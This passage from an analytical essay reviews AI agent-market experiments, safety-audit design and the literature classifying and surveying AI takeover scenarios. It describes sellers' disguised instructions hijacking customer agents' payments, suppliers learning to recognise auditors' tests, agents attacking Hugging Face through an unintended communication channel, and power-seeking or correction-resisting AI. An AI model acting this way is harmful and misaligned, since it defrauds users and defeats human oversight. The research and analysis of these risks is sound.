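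The fee on repetition addresses the junk in the shared database, which ordinary prices don't reflect. Abuse of enforcement is harder to avoid. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their rules need some central enforcement, which powerful people or the agents themselves could capture and use against others.

They argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single general intelligence, because people can regulate visible exchanges more readily than hidden thoughts. Drexler reasons similarly, and the argument is plausible for agents that stay within the market. But a market's rules don't govern exchanges outside it, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had found a way to communicate that their developers didn't intend.

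### Experiments with agent markets

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested how well competition serves customers when AI agents do both the buying and the selling. In their simulation, mostly the work of Microsoft researchers, some agents represented customers looking for a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and others represented the businesses. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The researchers ran each experiment five times and scored every purchase with the formula

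customer's gain = value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average and an agent finds a suitable one for $18, its customer gains $22. If the agent pays $15 at a restaurant without the required parking, the customer loses $15.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the leading models did worse, but still did better than picking a random business with the right menu or picking the cheapest one without knowing its other features. The agents benefited because they could ask businesses questions that would take a person many phone calls.

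More choice, however, left customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain in the larger restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they found.

The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Businesses competing for customers therefore have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their food.

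Marketplace rules could probably reduce this problem. In a separate test, leading models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in a list of search results. This suggests that a marketplace could keep the fastest reply from winning automatically by holding all offers for a minute and then showing them together.

Some sellers in the experiments also tried to cheat with false awards, invented reviews, warnings about rivals' food, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much more vulnerable, and disguised instructions often redirected all of their payments to the cheating seller. These models are at least a year old, so their successors may behave differently. In the simulated market, nothing carried over from one purchase to the next, whereas a real restaurant that lied about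 its awards might lose customers later.

Other experiments show that competition between AI sellers can push prices too low as well as leave them too high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient sellers kept prices 36% above the competitive level, but four managed only 11% and five only 3%. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers undercut one another until they were charging less than their goods cost. If an item costs $10 to make and everyone sells it for $9, customers save money until sellers go bankrupt, and may then have to buy from the only one left. Each seller helps its own customers by cutting prices, so training agents to be helpful in each conversation doesn't prevent the collapse.

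*Agent Bazaar* also studies a single agent that pretends to be many sellers and describes the same fraudulent goods in different words. A customer who compares five of the agent's listings thinks she is benefiting from competition when there isn't any.

### A rule requiring safety audits

Suppose an AI service that processes insurance claims costs 10 cents a job to run, or 13 cents with careful checks. A service that skips the checks does an average of 8 cents of damage per job, most of it to people other than the buyer. Buyers can't tell which services do the checks, so the careless service wins by charging 10 cents, although its total cost, including the damage, is 18 cents. A government then requires every supplier to pass a yearly audit that costs $1 million and confirms that the supplier does the checks.

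| Supplier | Jobs a year | Audit cost per job | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 billion | 0.1 cents | 13.1 cents |
| Medium | 50 million | 2 cents | 15 cents |
| Small | 2 million | 50 cents | 63 cents |

None of the authors discusses this rule, but their arguments apply to it. The rule does what Critch wants, because no supplier can win customers by skipping the checks. It also imposes a fixed cost, which Hanson says encourages large firms, and it would certainly drive out the small supplier. If the medium-sized supplier failed too, a client would have no rival company to ask for a second opinion, and Drexler's checks would depend on the large supplier's willingness to criticize itself.

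Spreading the cost of the three audits across every job would keep all three suppliers in business. The charge would be about 0.3 cents per job, bringing each supplier's total cost to about 13.3 cents per job. But a careless small supplier would do only $160,000 of damage a year, so a $1 million audit makes sense only if keeping that supplier in the market is worth a great deal. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules to depend on a company's size, so that the rules don't overburden small innovators. A lighter audit costing $20,000 would add 1 cent to each of the small supplier's jobs.

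The large supplier could exploit this by splitting itself into 500 companies of 2 million jobs each and asking for 500 light audits. To prevent that, the government would have to know who owns each company, which is a reason to tie every agent's identity to a legal owner, as *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes. Size is also a poor guide to danger in some industries. A tiny company whose AI designs viruses should probably face a stricter audit than a huge one whose AI processes dental claims.

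Christiano's concern about proxies applies to the audit itself. If a supplier can spend 1 cent a job to learn to recognize the auditor's test cases, it can skip the real checks and undercut a careful rival by 2 cents. Auditors could make this harder by keeping their tests secret and changing them often. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want to hide the exact thresholds that would trigger an intervention in the markets they propose.

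If suppliers choose their own auditors, auditors compete to be lenient. The government could instead assign auditors at random, pay them from the charge on each job, and have a second firm repeat some audits. An auditor that missed a serious fault would lose future work to the firm that found it.

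## How researchers classify and rate these scenarios

A safety audit can catch a careless supplier, but it may miss a failure caused by interactions among many suppliers' services. Which protections deserve the most effort therefore depends on which kind of catastrophe is more likely. Since 2020, researchers have sorted the published scenarios by their assumptions and, in one survey, asked specialists how likely they thought each one was.

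### How a bad outcome becomes permanent

In Part I of *What failure looks like*, where AI systems pursue measurable proxies, it isn't entirely clear why people couldn't eventually change course. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, proposed five reasons:

| What stops people from changing course | Clarke's example | Does it also apply to bounded services? |
|---|---|---|
| Each organization gains by using AI, even if all of them would be better off using less | Police departments keep biased prediction software because fixing the problem would take more staff | Yes |
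| Influential people profit from the AI and oppose regulation | Facebook lobbies against new rules | Yes |
| Nobody can be sure that things are getting worse | People still disagree about whether capitalism is good in the long run | Yes |
| People depend on the AI and lose the skills to replace it | Giving up electricity would destabilize society | Yes |
| The AI systems resist | An AI cuts funding for research into better systems | Much less |

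Clarke discusses bounded services only in connection with resistance, so the other answers in the last column are inferences. He imagines a police service that has until the end of the day to minimize complaints. It has no reason to run a long campaign persuading the public that complaining is useless, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. He concludes that our prospects "certainly seem better in CAIS-type scenarios".

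Vanessa Kosoy replied that long-term planning on open-ended problems brings large economic, political and military gains, so people have strong incentives to build more general systems. Clarke's reassurance therefore depends on services staying bounded. Rohin Shah thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect a permanent loss of control. If he is right, bounded services would weaken only one of these reasons.

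Clarke also looked for historical precedents. In New Zealand, Māori tribes sold land to the British partly to get guns, because tribes with guns devastated those without. Trade made the Māori richer at first, but the British used the land to bring in more settlers, and later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The adoption of farming is a closer precedent for CAIS, because it didn't require an opponent like the British. Farming may have made people less healthy, but farmers outnumbered foragers, and their descendants were too numerous to live by hunting and had probably forgotten how. Clarke considers such comparisons far from decisive.

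He also left open how bad the result would be. It could range from slow extinction to a world better than today's, in which human values are only one of many influences on the future. He thought Christiano had something like the better outcome in mind.

### Speed, number of systems and goals

In 2021 Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven scenarios in which AI takes over the most important decisions. They distinguished the scenarios mainly by whether AI's abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and which goals those systems pursue. A system may pursue the wrong goal because its developers rewarded the wrong thing (*outer misalignment*) or because it learned a goal other than the one they rewarded (*inner misalignment*).

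| Scenario | Sudden jump in ability? | Systems that take over | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Yes | One | Either kind of misalignment |
| Critch's fast story of automated organizations | Yes | Many | Production and exchange |
| Christiano's Part I | No | Many | Proxies fairly close to what people want |
| Christiano's 2021 story | No | Many | Making the world look good to people |
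| Critch's Production Web | No | Many | Production |
| Christiano's Part II | No | Many | Unintended goals that make influence useful |
| Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | No, but progress is much faster than today | One | Either kind of misalignment |

Clarke and Martin expected more harmful goals to cause disaster sooner. In Part I, they gave roughly even odds that AI would leave some humans alone. In the Production Web, they thought extinction was the only likely outcome, because the companies don't try to win human approval. But systems with such crude goals would cause more visible accidents before the disaster, so competition would have to be stronger to keep people using them.

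Martin developed this point in a follow-up written with Clarke's help. Fast scenarios assume that an AI can seize power before anyone responds, while slow ones assume that people respond badly for years. He thought it would be as unrealistic for deployment to continue while accidents kept getting worse as for the United States and the Soviet Union to have used nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a brief advantage. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a small piece of evidence for his view.

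The follow-up also considers how "hackable" alignment is, or how far people can keep AI well behaved with a series of small fixes. If small fixes always work, people stay in control. If they hardly ever work, early accidents may put people off using AI. The slow scenarios are most plausible in between, when fixes work long enough for society to become dependent on AI and then stop working.

### Power-seeking and interaction

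*Threat Model Literature Review*, by Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), classifies the scenarios differently, by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. One cause is specification gaming, in which training rewards bad behaviour, as when a police AI earns a better score by suppressing complaints. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. Both can occur in the same system.

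The path can be either a misaligned system that seeks power or the interaction of several systems. The group put Part II on the power-seeking path, with both technical causes contributing, and Part I and the Production Web on the interaction path, with specification gaming as the cause.

A scenario belongs on the interaction path if the harm comes from complicated interactions among AI systems that people rely on and can't easily stop. In a companion piece, *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), the group expected every realistic scenario to involve several systems, so having many isn't enough to put a scenario on this path. The group admitted that it hadn't analysed the path much, and it found no published scenario in which goal misgeneralization led to catastrophe in this way. Its members agreed that a power-seeking AI was the most likely source of a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

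The two classifications disagree about Part I. Clarke and Martin treated the AI in all seven scenarios as highly *agentic*, meaning it can carry out long-term plans to reach large-scale objectives. Kenton and colleagues noted that Christiano also seems to have imagined power-seeking in Part I, but they analysed it without power-seeking because many readers understand it that way and it is then more distinct from the other scenarios. Under this reading, they found it harder to believe that people couldn't fix the problem, and wondered whether the result would be much worse than a society run by shareholders and corrupt officials.

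### Where a world of services falls

Neither classification includes CAIS, which is a model of how AI develops rather than a catastrophe scenario, so its position has to be inferred. On Clarke and Martin's variables, CAIS involves many systems, and progress may be fast or slow. Its services may pursue poor proxies, but most are much less agentic than the AI in the seven scenarios. CAIS is therefore closest to Part I as Kenton and colleagues analysed it, with harmful interactions but no power-seeking.

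Clarke and Martin thought non-agentic AI couldn't plausibly take over, since it would be worse than humans at making plans. They left open whether it could cause an existential catastrophe in some other way, which is the possibility that matters most for CAIS. Their variables include the number of AI systems but not the number of owners, although who owns the services affects how easily people can correct them.

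One reader thought Drexler's world wasn't far from Critch's fast story and that a gradual range of outcomes probably connected the two. AI systems in an economy have to offer something others will pay for, which teaches them to cooperate. A respondent accepted that a good multipolar future was possible if people could correct bad behaviour by withholding rewards, but predicted few intermediate outcomes, because people would either keep control of the future or go on losing it.

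### The 2021 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported the views of people who worked on these problems. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers, most of them at leading organizations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had occurred:

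| Scenario | Definition |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value |
| Part II | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause extinction or the permanent loss of all human influence |
| Part I | AIs pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose *some* influence, excluding cases that also fit either scenario above |
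| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans that causes the catastrophe |
| Misuse | Someone intentionally misuses AI, excluding the wars above |
| Other | Anything else |

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". These medians add up to at most 82.5% rather than 100%, because a few very high answers have little effect on a median. Suppose three researchers each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. Every scenario then has a median of 10%, although each researcher strongly favours one.

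The actual answers partly fit this pattern. Almost two-thirds of respondents gave at least three options a probability of 10% or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher. Respondents were also unsure of their estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (as certain as they would be about a fair die).

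The median respondent gave a total of 50% to "Superintelligence" and Christiano's two parts, and 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field. They may have found the older scenario less convincing, or may just have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

The survey is good evidence that these researchers did not agree on any one scenario in 2020. It can't establish which mechanism is real, because respondents were forecasting events that nobody has observed, often based on the same few essays. The ratings also assume that an AI catastrophe occurs, so they don't show how likely any scenario is overall. If two people both give Part I 15%, but one puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the other at 60%, their overall probabilities for Part I are 0.3% and 9%.

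Risk estimates also depend on who is surveyed. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that in a survey from 2012–2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at about 7%. The 2020 survey went mainly to people who had chosen to work on AI risk.

### How the definitions change the numbers

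The exclusions in the definition of Part I can make it look less important than respondents think it is. Suppose a researcher believes that proxies play a major part in 40% of AI catastrophes, and that influence-seeking systems then take over in three-quarters of those cases. She has to count that 30% under Part II, which leaves 10% for Part I. A colleague who thinks proxies play a major part in 10% of catastrophes, and never lead to influence-seeking, would also give Part I 10%.

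The definitions also combine a cause with a degree of harm. In Part I humanity loses some influence, and in Part II it loses all of it or dies out. It is unclear which part covers a world where AI systems pursuing proxies destroy humanity without seeking influence. Someone who expects Part I to leave people rich but less powerful may also not consider it an existential catastrophe, and so will give it a low number even if she thinks it very likely.

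Respondents could also interpret "catastrophe" in different ways. The survey was meant to include any catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, including a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe advanced AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to count such cases, and a reader objected to combining the dangers of too much AI with those of too little.

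"Other" had the highest median, but some of the scenarios respondents described under it were variations on the named ones. Critch had not yet published the Production Web, and a respondent with a similar scenario in mind could have put it under either Part I or "other", so the survey has no separate estimate for the kind of process he describes.

### Later surveys

No later survey seems to have repeated this comparison or rated gradual and multipolar failures separately from takeover by a single system. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a question that covers all of these outcomes together.

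Field (2025) examined the beliefs behind such numbers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of the 1,090 people contacted, 111 replied. Field found two clusters of beliefs, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool without its own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Neither cluster describes someone who expects AI to consist of bounded tools but fears what those tools will do together.

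A survey of people attending a 2026 summit on existential risk has a similar gap. The 59 respondents who agreed to publication gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. One respondent wouldn't call people disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

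The summit survey separated takeover by misaligned AI from takeover by humans using AI, but neither category distinguishes scenarios with one AI from those with many. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on takeover by humans using AI. One reader suspected that essays on the summit's reading list had influenced this answer, though an organizer thought the effect was smaller than the reader implied.

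A survey comparing Drexler's scenario with Christiano's and Critch's would need to include separate questions about how many AI systems are involved, who owns them, whether any of them seeks power, and whether people could still recover. Researchers could then report a high risk from AI services that don't seek power, which they can't do in any of these surveys.
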